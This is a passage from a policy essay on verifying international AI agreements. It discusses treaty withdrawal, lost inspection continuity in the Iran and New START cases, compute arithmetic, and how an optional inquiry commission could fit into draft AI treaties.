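The text also has to define when an inquiry begins. In the International Court of Justice, a case begins when the accuser files it. A commission may need weeks after a request to appoint its investigators, and an accused state could use those weeks to leave. Drafters should therefore protect every inquiry against withdrawal as soon as the request arrives. Even then, the investigators would need the accused state's records. Judges were able to decide the Nicaragua and Ingabire cases without the defendants' participation because the other side had its own evidence. An accuser will often lack such evidence when the alleged violation is a secret training run.

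Violations discovered after a state has left are harder to deal with. Suppose B finishes an undeclared run in March and gives a year's notice in April, and A finds out about the run two years later. The Nottebohm rule does not help A, because no inquiry began before B left. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave notice in June 2026 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, and they remain responsible for obligations that arose while they were members. The court's investigation in Mali will continue, but the court has no public investigation in the other two countries, according to Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the court can open one after a state has left. An AI agreement could allow requests for inquiries into events before the exit for a fixed period afterwards, perhaps three years. The state that left should have the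 same right against the others during that period, because otherwise it could face accusations without being able to make its own.

Such a right would be of little use if B could delete its records on the day it left. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves obligations that a treaty has already created but frees the leaving state from performing the treaty any further, and lawyers could argue over which rule covers a duty to keep logs. The agreement should state that the duty continues until the period for requests ends. It could also require B to deposit fingerprints of its logs and checkpoints with a neutral institution before the notice period expires, although B could still refuse to hand over the files themselves.

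## What would revoked consent mean for commitments on training runs and deployment?

When a state revokes its consent, inspectors lose both their access and their continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them say that nothing relevant changed between two dates. Visits can resume, but inspectors may be unable to reconstruct the record of the missing months. Iran is the best-documented case, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has reported on its shrinking access there every few months.

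### How inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. From January 2016 it also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to nuclear sites and is unrelated to the Geneva protocol of a similar name. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so it was applying it voluntarily, much as a state accepts an optional commission. The IAEA also monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

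The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the rest, including the protocol. Iran and the IAEA agreed on a stopgap under which the cameras would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal until Iran returned to the deal. The IAEA (2022) described this as a way to recover continuity of knowledge later.

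That left the evidence with the state under inspection. In September 2021 inspectors examined four cameras from a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. Iran said an incident there had destroyed one of them. That camera's data storage was missing from the debris, and the inspectors could not tell whether the recordings from the other three were recoverable (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*). According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently dropped significantly further.

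In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras. Five months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what recovery would involve. Inspectors would have to check that the sealed recordings were complete and unaltered, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Iran would have to supply all related records, which the inspectors would test by other means. Even then, they would struggle to confirm Iran's stock of centrifuges for the five months without cameras. They could eventually establish a new baseline, but could not rule out that Iran had been far more active during the gap than before it.

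By May 2025, before the sites were bombed, the agency had gone more than four years without this monitoring and had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges (IAEA, 2025).

Suppose inspectors count 5,000 centrifuges on the day the cameras come down, and two years later Iran shows them 9,000. They can confirm those 9,000, but if the workshops could have made 6,000 in the meantime, another 2,000 may be somewhere else. Production records would reduce the doubt, but inspectors would be relying on records that Iran wrote.

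Inspectors knew much more about Iran's uranium, because a separate and compulsory safeguards agreement still gave them regular access to the enrichment plants. That access ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The United States joined the bombing, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. By September, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium too.

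Attempts to restart inspections have mostly failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), from June, therefore repeated a year-old estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. The IAEA could not determine the current amount or location. It had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 attacks began, one day after Iran announced the plant. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

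On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month. In November the agency was still urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

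### New START: a limit without inspectors

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data twice a year. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. Both governments said they would still respect the limits.

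Without inspections, each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers by satellite, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023). Warheads were harder, because a single missile can carry several. The brief predicted that confidence about them would fall over time, and the US State Department's annual reports bear this out:

- At the end of 2022, Russia was likely under the warhead limit (Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*).
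- In mid-2023, it had not engaged in significant activity above the limits (Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*).
- In 2024, it had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it, though not on a large scale (Z102.3's *State Dept*).

The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says the department could not decide whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit, because Russia had failed to provide inspections and data and had been close to the limit in its last update. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, so two more would have broken the treaty. If it had declared 1,000, the Americans could probably have remained confident of its compliance for years. Similarly, if a state's largest known AI training run used a hundredth of the permitted computing, outsiders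 could go without inspections for longer than if it used nearly all of it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, 2026). Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Neither country now has a legally binding limit on its deployed strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026).

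For three years, the United States had a Russian promise that it could not fully check, and then the promise ended. If a state stopped admitting inspectors but remained a party to an AI agreement, the other parties would likewise have a promise they could not fully check.

### Six training runs in six months

Suppose B has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40 per cent utilisation. In a day they perform

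100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 29 days. If the agreement requires six months' notice before a state can leave, B has time for six consecutive runs of this size while it is still legally a party. It could instead put all the computing into one run of about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These are upper limits. Developers spend weeks on preparation, failed attempts and tests, so B would probably not finish six useful models. But it needs only one, and on a larger cluster of a million chips, the run would take three days.

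A notice period protects the other parties only if inspections continue until its last day. If they do, A can watch B's data centres for six months and get its own chips, staff and defences ready. If B then starts a forbidden run on the day it becomes free to do so, A could start an equivalent one the same day and finish at about the same time, provided it has as many chips. If B instead disconnects the meters on the day it gives notice, it could have a six-month lead by the time it leaves.

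Neither Iran nor Russia let inspectors keep working through a notice period. Iran gave the IAEA eight days' warning in February 2021, and Russia ended the treaty's notifications and data exchanges without withdrawing from it. An AI agreement could make it a violation to cut off inspectors during the notice period. An inquiry that had already begun would then remain lawful, but the rule would not itself restore the investigators' access to the building.

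B could not disconnect its meters secretly, which is some help to A. The other parties would know within hours that the readings had stopped, though not why, and would have about 29 days to decide on a response before B could complete a run. International organisations seldom act that quickly. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until almost fifteen months later. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete fifteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

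### How quickly a chip count goes out of date

After B leaves, A still has the last verified count of B's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method as finding the chips once and then keeping them under observation, for instance with cameras. Once observation ends, the count starts to lose its value because B may move the chips it had or acquire more.

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling roughly every seven months. Nobody knows whether B would match that growth, particularly if other states stopped selling it chips. The table starts from a verified count of 100,000 chips and converts later purchases into the equivalent number of chips of that speed.

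| Time since the last count | If B grows by half each year | If B keeps up with the world | Fastest run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Six months | 122,000 | 182,000 | 16 days |
| One year | 150,000 | 330,000 | 9 days |
| Two years | 225,000 | 1,090,000 | 3 days |

After two years, the higher estimate is almost five times the lower one and eleven times the verified count. If A's defence ministry is cautious, it will plan for the higher figure even if B has bought nothing. B's exit can therefore speed up A's programme without B training any models.

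The count also becomes less useful for working out the most B could have done. On the day of the last inspection, A could say that B needed at least 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later B might need only nine days, so it could complete a run during even a short gap in satellite coverage or in a spy's reports.

Chipmakers' sales records would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it. American officials and journalists have studied chip smuggling into China closely, yet the high end of Epoch AI's plausible range for the amount smuggled is still more than five times the low end.

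If B came back after two years, inspectors could count its chips again and start a new record. They could compare serial numbers with the old list and ask about any missing chips, but they could not find out what the chips had computed in the meantime unless B had kept its logs and was willing to hand them over. Chips that store fingerprints of their own memory, as Shavit proposed, might provide some of this information. But like the IAEA's sealed recordings, the fingerprints would be intact only if B had left them alone.

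### What outsiders can still see

| Evidence | After B revokes its consent | Main limitation or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Past findings | Still valid for the dates they cover | They reveal nothing about later events |
| Satellite images | Continue | They do not show what the chips compute |
| Chipmakers' sales records | Continue if the makers are abroad and cooperate | They miss smuggled chips and B's own production |
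| Rental records from data centres abroad | Continue if the host state still accepts inquiries | They miss runs on B's own territory |
| Other governments' intelligence | Continues | Governments will seldom publish it |
| Site visits and chip counts | End at once | Nobody can check whether the declared chips are still there |
| Live logs and power meters | End at once | Nobody outside B can tell training from ordinary use |
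| Re-running parts of the training | Ends at once | B's declarations become unsupported claims |

After consent is revoked, the remaining evidence mostly concerns hardware and buildings, and verifiers lose evidence of what the hardware did. Satellites had a similar limit under New START, where they could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. In Iran, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan that had held highly enriched uranium, and activity at two enrichment sites (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Without access, the IAEA could not tell what the activity was for. Activity at a data centre would be even harder to interpret, because data centres are normally busy.

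Past findings are still somewhat useful to intelligence agencies as a starting point, and they can embarrass a state that later contradicts them. They can also mislead. News reports still say Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, as though the figure were current, although nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since the bombing.

B also loses by leaving, because acceptance is reciprocal and B can no longer request an inquiry into A. When Russia suspended New START, Washington halted its own verification measures, including the data exchange, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. A government that revokes its consent therefore has to believe that it can do without information about its rival or get it some other way. The United States is an open society and reveals more without inspections than China does, so losing the right to request inquiries would deter Washington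 more than Beijing only if American intelligence on China were poor.

### Models outlast the agreement

A commitment not to train above a threshold at least covers something B has to do again for each new model, whereas a deployment commitment covers a model that B already has and keeps after leaving.

Suppose outside experts have tested B's model, and B runs it behind the promised filter against cyberattacks. The day after B leaves, it can switch off the filter and give the model to its army. This takes no new training run, building or extra electricity, so satellite images would not show the change. The tests are still useful to A as a record of what the model could do when the experts examined it, though B may have trained it further since then.

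Copying makes the problem worse. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about two minutes. Scher and Thiergart say that one promising way to monitor a model's use is to secure its parameters so that they never leave a particular data centre, and to watch that data centre closely. If the monitoring stops for an afternoon, inspectors can never again be sure that they know about every copy.

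Lost assurance is easier to restore with uranium, because uranium cannot be copied as a model can. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh what remained and compare it with the earlier figure. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site. Inspectors who found B's model on its registered machines would learn nothing about copies elsewhere, so even a sincere return to the agreement would not restore the old assurance.

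The other parties would have the strongest assurance if B had never finished the model. This is a reason to place the main checks on training and the period before first use, when there is still something to prevent. For the same reason, an agreement that covers only deployment gives the other parties very little assurance when someone leaves.

Some developers put a model's parameters (its weights) on the internet for anyone to download. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had. If B had published a model before leaving, its exit would not change who could use it. The other parties could still test the model themselves, but neither they nor B could restore safeguards that users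 had removed.

A state's exit therefore has the least effect on published models, which nobody could control anyway. It has more effect on models that B's companies offer to customers, though outsiders can still query these through ordinary accounts if B does not block them. It has the most effect on models that only B's companies or government use, because outsiders lose their last way of knowing that such models exist.

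### The American reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

The United States has already revoked a domestic reporting duty for large training runs. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

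The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second at its peak to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The 100,000 chips in the example above have exactly that peak capacity.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used its powers to make developers report, especially on their safety tests. The Commerce Department also ran a pilot survey. In September 2024 it proposed making the reports quarterly, covering current activities and plans for the next six months, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. It never adopted the proposal. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, President Trump revoked the order. The government does not appear to have published what the companies reported, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information was.

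The rule unfortunately ended just as training runs were becoming large enough to fall under it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably the first public model above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that its training took several times 10²⁶ operations.

No federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. Companies share some information with the government voluntarily, and the White House accord of September 2026 adds further voluntary controls. The nearest legal substitute is a California law, in force since January 2026, that also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model above that threshold, and must tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But the law does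 not require developers to announce training runs in advance or say where their chips are, the two things an investigator checking a training commitment would most want to know.

Whatever the Commerce Department learned about clusters is also out of date. If AI computing power has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a complete list from January 2025 would cover only about a tenth of today's capacity.

The American case differs from a revoked acceptance because no other state had relied on the rule and the United States broke no promise by ending it. But it points to a weakness that exit clauses would not address. A state could keep its acceptance of an AI commission in force while repealing the domestic law that made its companies keep records. It would formally remain open to inquiries but have far fewer records to show investigators. The repeal could take a single signature, as it did in January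 2025, and no treaty body would receive notice.

### A warning to others, or cover for the leaver?

Optimistically, revoked consent could serve as a warning. A government that plans to break its promises may leave the inspection system first, which tells the others whom to watch. The United States had three years between Russia's suspension of New START and the end of the treaty's limits. Iran's steps were also public, so governments could respond to each with resolutions, sanctions and offers to negotiate.

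Arguably, leaving an AI agreement should also be punished less severely than cheating on it. When Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel mines, they explained that they might need mines against a Russian attack. They broke no promise, and everyone knew what had changed. A government that leaves an AI agreement openly before it starts a forbidden training run does less harm than one that stays and trains in secret. If the penalties were equal, some governments would choose to cheat.

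But a warning is useful only if it is specific, and governments leave agreements for many reasons. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations at once. If an AI commission had been on the list, foreign governments could not have told whether Washington had something to hide in its data centres or just disliked international organisations. The three Sahel states that jointly announced their departure from the International Criminal Court made one another's motives similarly unclear.

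How strongly a state's withdrawal suggests cheating depends on how often honest states withdraw. As an invented example, suppose 40 states have accepted an AI commission and two of them plan to cheat. Each of the two has an 80 per cent chance of leaving before it cheats. In an ordinary year, 2 per cent of the 38 honest states also leave. On average, 1.6 cheats and 0.76 honest states leave, so about two thirds of the leavers are cheats, and suspicion is reasonable. Now suppose a trade war or a quarrel over the commission's budget drives out a quarter of the honest states in one year. On average, 11.1 states then leave, and only 14 per cent of them are cheats. A cheat that waits for such a year is harder to identify, because the other parties must watch about eleven states with the intelligence resources they had planned for two or three.

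Iran's case supports both readings. Its government says the attacks have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and a country under bombardment has an obvious reason not to tell foreigners where its uranium is. That explanation is weaker for sites that nobody bombed. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, and in spring 2026 Iran admitted inspectors to none of them outside Bushehr. Iran may be hiding something, withholding access as a bargaining chip, or worried that inspectors' reports would help attackers choose their next targets. Outsiders do not have enough evidence to distinguish these motives.

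The response to a warning can also destroy the remaining evidence. Until 12 June 2025, inspectors could still measure Iran's uranium, even though they had lost track of its centrifuges. The attacks that followed damaged the plants, drove out the inspectors and gave Iran grounds to keep them out. If a state attacked a rival's data centres after the rival left an AI agreement, it might destroy the logs and checkpoints that could have shown whether the rival had carried out a secret training run, while a copy of the model survived elsewhere.

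For AI, the optimistic reading also depends on how quickly a state can act after it leaves. Russia's suspension was a useful warning partly because it takes years to build missiles and warheads in large numbers. A state with 100,000 chips needs a month for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it could finish within a month of leaving if it had prepared the run beforehand. The other parties would have to judge within weeks why it left, using satellite images and sales records, which are weak evidence of motive. They could learn more by asking for a small concession, such as a last count of the chips before the cameras come down. A government that is leaving over a budget dispute could easily agree to that.

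## How could an optional body be built into an AI agreement?

None of the main proposals for verifying an AI agreement appears to include an inquiry commission that states could choose to accept. The most detailed one makes inspections compulsory for every member. The others focus on technical checks, or on why the United States and China should cooperate. Drafters who want an optional commission would have to add it to one of these designs.

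### What the existing proposals choose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has produced the most complete drafts. Its researchers want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model with that much compute.

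A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains the clauses. Every party would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors from a new agency could monitor it continuously. If a party or the agency's analysts suspected a hidden site, a 15-member council would vote on a challenge inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats. Eight votes would be enough to approve the inspection, and nothing in the draft stops the accused state from voting. The accused state would then have 24 hours to admit inspectors whom both it and the accuser had approved. Inspectors could share only information relevant to the treaty, and could make at most 20 such visits to any one country in a year.

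A state that refused would break the treaty. The council could respond by demanding closer monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on data centres. A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them permanently under supervision. Other states could still attack its facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

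These terms follow from MIRI's view of the danger. The annotations compare a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a treaty based on that view can hardly let states choose whether to accept inspection. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary submission of chips, because some states would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. But their own version starts with a council of two members, the United States and China. If that council also approved inspections by majority vote, either government could block an inspection of itself, so inspections meant to be compulsory would require its consent.

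In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and add a jointly checked data centre for confidential computations. They treat the choice of institution separately, including whether verification needs an international one.

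*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the methods vary in maturity. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Just Security published their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), a day later. Neither the abstract by Shih and colleagues nor the summary of Part I mentions an inquiry commission.

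Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools, without taking a side on whether AI needs its own version of the agency. The most feasible was a database of public information, such as company announcements, patents and chip shipments, because nobody has to consent to it. She rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She rated confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre lower, because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

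### Where a commission would fit

An optional commission could investigate anomalies that monitoring has flagged. In MIRI's treaty draft, one council of governments authorises inspections, decides whether a state broke the treaty and recommends the punishment. Its members would have reasons to protect their allies and embarrass their rivals. A commission of experts could establish what caused an unusual power reading before the governments voted on a response. It would have better evidence than most commissions get, because the meters would have been running during the event.

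Investigating cross-border incidents is a more modest task, and probably easier to agree on. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the new US-China incident channel as a confidence-building measure. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* goes further, proposing consultation and review after an incident and a role for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. A commission could carry out that review, and would have the advantage of seeing records from both countries. A full explanation of the July attack required both the traces of the intrusion, which Hugging Face had, and the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI had.

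Governments might consent to such an inquiry because it could proceed without accusing either side of breaking a promise. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Washington might welcome a finding that they had done so by accident. An inquiry would be much less helpful to a government that had ordered the attack.

The commission could also admit states that are not ready for routine inspection. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement as political will grows. Accepting inquiries into specific allegations could be an intermediate step, since a state would open its data centres only when there were grounds for an inquiry.

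The objection that an optional body gives false assurance is most serious here, because other governments might relax about a state that had accepted the commission but would never face an inquiry. Drafters can reduce this risk by forbidding the commission to certify that a state is complying in general. It would answer one question about one place and period, and its annual report would list the pairs of states it has no authority to examine. Acceptance could also expire after, say, five years, so that a state had to renew it or move on to routine inspection. Politicians would still quote a favourable report as if it proved general compliance. An optional commission is the wrong instrument for an agreement in which a single missed violation would be a catastrophe, as MIRI believes. It suits agreements that can tolerate some gaps in verification, such as the one Daley imagines, in which states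 warn each other of large training runs.

An optional commission would also be unnecessary if governments were willing to accept much more intrusive inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read staff communications and work logs. This requires no new technology, but a government would have to let its main rival read its best companies' internal messages. An optional commission is meant for governments that are unwilling to allow that.

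### Getting the important states to accept

With an opt-out, as under the torture convention, perhaps nine in ten parties would accept an AI commission. It could then examine 81 per cent of the possible pairs of states, compared with 19 per cent for the Commission. Many of the additional states would have few chips of their own, but some would host data centres where foreign companies rent computing power. However, a cautious government might stay out of the whole agreement to avoid a public argument about opting out, and the most important states might opt out anyway.

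Drafters could provide that the commission starts work only when certain states with major computing power have accepted it. No state would then pay for, or fight a parliamentary battle over, a commission that could not examine that state's main rival. But each state on the list would get a veto. If there are five and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is 33 per cent. With only the United States and China on the list, it is 64 per cent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. It seems better to let the commission start with any ten or twenty willing states, and to let the United States and China each make a declaration that takes effect only if the other makes one too.

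States may be more willing to accept an optional body if doing so brings benefits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the OPCW attracts members by helping them with peaceful uses of chemistry, and the IAEA by helping them with nuclear energy. An AI agreement could offer access to chips. MIRI's drafts go further and deny non-members AI chips altogether. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

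Chips are an awkward reward, though, because a state keeps them after it withdraws and can use them for the training runs the agreement limits. Access to rented computing power abroad would be safer, since the host can cut it off the same day. Neither reward would do much to persuade the United States, which already has most of the world's AI computing power.

The commission may not really be optional if a state that refuses it loses its chip supply. A small country with no chip industry would have almost no choice. The United States could refuse and lose little, and so could China if it made enough chips of its own. Strong incentives would therefore coerce the least important states but not the most important ones, which is a more serious problem than the misleading word "optional". Drafters could reduce it by making some duties compulsory for every party, such as keeping records and giving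 notice before leaving, and letting states choose only whether to admit investigators. They should also state exactly which benefits depend on acceptance, so that other governments cannot keep adding penalties for a lawful refusal.

### Making an acceptance worth having

An exception for military data centres could be broad enough to make the commitment meaningless, so drafters might cap its total size instead of negotiating over each building. For example, a state could exempt sites it had listed in advance, up to a combined total of 2,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips perform about 6.9 × 10²² FLOP a day and would need almost four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The state could keep some work secret but could not hide a large training run at the exempt sites. However, the cap would have to fall as chips and training methods improved, someone would have to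 count the chips, and armies are likely to want far more than 2,000. If a government refused any cap, the others would at least learn that its acceptance of the body meant little.

Automatic triggers, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed, would spare governments the embarrassment of making an accusation, but they can produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, 500 monitored data centres produced 60 false alarms a year, and only about 3 per cent of inspections found a violation. MIRI's treaty draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to clarify the matter. A commission could require the same step before opening an inquiry. If written explanations resolved nine in ten false alarms but also led the commission to dismiss one in three of the real violations its meters had detected, it would hold far fewer inquiries, and about 17 per cent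 of them would find a violation.

A yearly limit on visits, like the 20 in the treaty draft, works badly with automatic triggers. If half of the 500 data centres were in one country, false alarms alone would trigger about 30 visits a year there. The country could deliberately produce a few odd power readings to use up its quota by March, then start a secret run. Limiting only the visits that governments request makes more sense, because it protects against harassment without letting a country exhaust the quota before it cheats.

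Every party, including those that have not accepted the commission, should have to preserve its logs. Otherwise a state that later gave ad hoc consent might have no records to show. Storage is affordable. A full training checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so a thousand of them would fit on 50 large hard disks. The largest models need many times more, but storage still costs little compared with training. Developers will worry more about theft, because an archive of checkpoints is among the most valuable things a spy could steal. The commission could therefore hold only fingerprints of the files. It could also hold hardware lists like those Krawec describes, sealed until an inquiry needed them.

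Someone in each country would have to check that companies kept their records, and neither the American nor the Chinese government looks ready to run such a system. Lee and Hedlin report in Delo that the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese state has more power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share the oversight, and some lack technical staff.

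### Raising the cost of refusing or leaving

The Commission's experience suggests that governments can ignore an offer of an inquiry without much consequence. An AI commission could at least publish each request, the date and the answer. This would take very little effort, require no access and give other governments something specific to ask about. But a government could make a flimsy allegation just to get a refusal onto the public record, and a state that expected this might not accept the commission in the first place. The commission should therefore publish only after its own experts have found that the evidence justifies an inquiry, and should let the accused state publish its reasons alongside.

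A long notice period for withdrawal protects the other parties only if inspections continue until the last day. MIRI's draft treaty also requires the departing state to give up its chips. The draft permits withdrawal when a state's "supreme interests" are in danger, and a government in that position seems unlikely to surrender hardware it thinks it needs, though the threat of attack is meant to make it comply.

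Notice for withdrawing from an optional commission could demand much less of a state, which would remain in the main agreement, keep its chips and only be open to inquiries for another year. A year's notice for leaving the agreement itself is harder to accept, particularly for the country in the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the lead is still that short, Washington would lose it in a year of keeping to the limits while Beijing ignored them. An American negotiator would probably ask for a shorter notice period, or for the right to stop complying once the commission had found a violation by the other side. That right would give Washington a reason to want the commission to work.

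### One flagged data centre, three endings

The earlier dispute between A and B concerned a data centre that drew a great deal of power for three months. Suppose the centre has 10,000 H100s and the agreement requires B to declare any run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Every party has installed sealed power meters and deposits daily fingerprints of its logs with a neutral registry.

If both states have accepted the commission, the inquiry might go like this:

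| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power readings do not match B's declarations, and the system automatically asks B to explain |
| 5 | B answers that the hall was serving customers |
| 6 | The experts find the answer too vague, and the commission opens an inquiry |
| 7 | Investigators from a list that both states approved in advance enter the hall, count the chips and check the logs against their fingerprints |
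| 8–37 | The investigators re-run one sample of the customers' work each day on jointly checked machines |
| 45 | B comments on the draft report |
| 50 | All accepting states receive the findings |

B's logs attribute 700,000 of the hall's 900,000 chip-days to customers, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. Even if the chips had spent all of that time training at full speed, they would have performed

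200,000 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is below the threshold. A secret run above it needs at least 289,000 chip-days, so B would have to have invented at least 89,000 chip-days of customer work, or about 13 per cent of what it claimed. If re-running reliably exposes invented work, 30 samples chosen at random have a 98 per cent chance of including some. All 30 match. The commission reports that the hall almost certainly did not carry out an undeclared run above the threshold.

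The result assumes 16-bit numbers. In the faster 8-bit format, the unexplained time could be just enough for a forbidden run, so the investigators would also have to establish which format B used. They wouldn't learn what B did with the 200,000 chip-days, but A isn't entitled to know that as long as the total is too small for a forbidden run.

B might object that the inquiry was a pretext for espionage. The objection has some merit, since an investigator might tell A what the team had learned about the hall. But A would not have chosen the building, because the meter raised the alarm. Unlike an accuser under Article 90, A would also receive only the findings, so it would have to trust investigators whose work it could not check. A government that considers even the number of its chips a vital secret should not accept the commission, however the agreement is worded.

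Now suppose B has signed the main agreement but not accepted the commission. The commission asks for ad hoc consent on day 6, and B refuses. The commission can still use the meter readings and the chipmaker's sales records, which show that 10,000 chips were busy for 90 days. At 50 per cent utilisation, the chips could have performed 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run, but the commission has no evidence that one took place.

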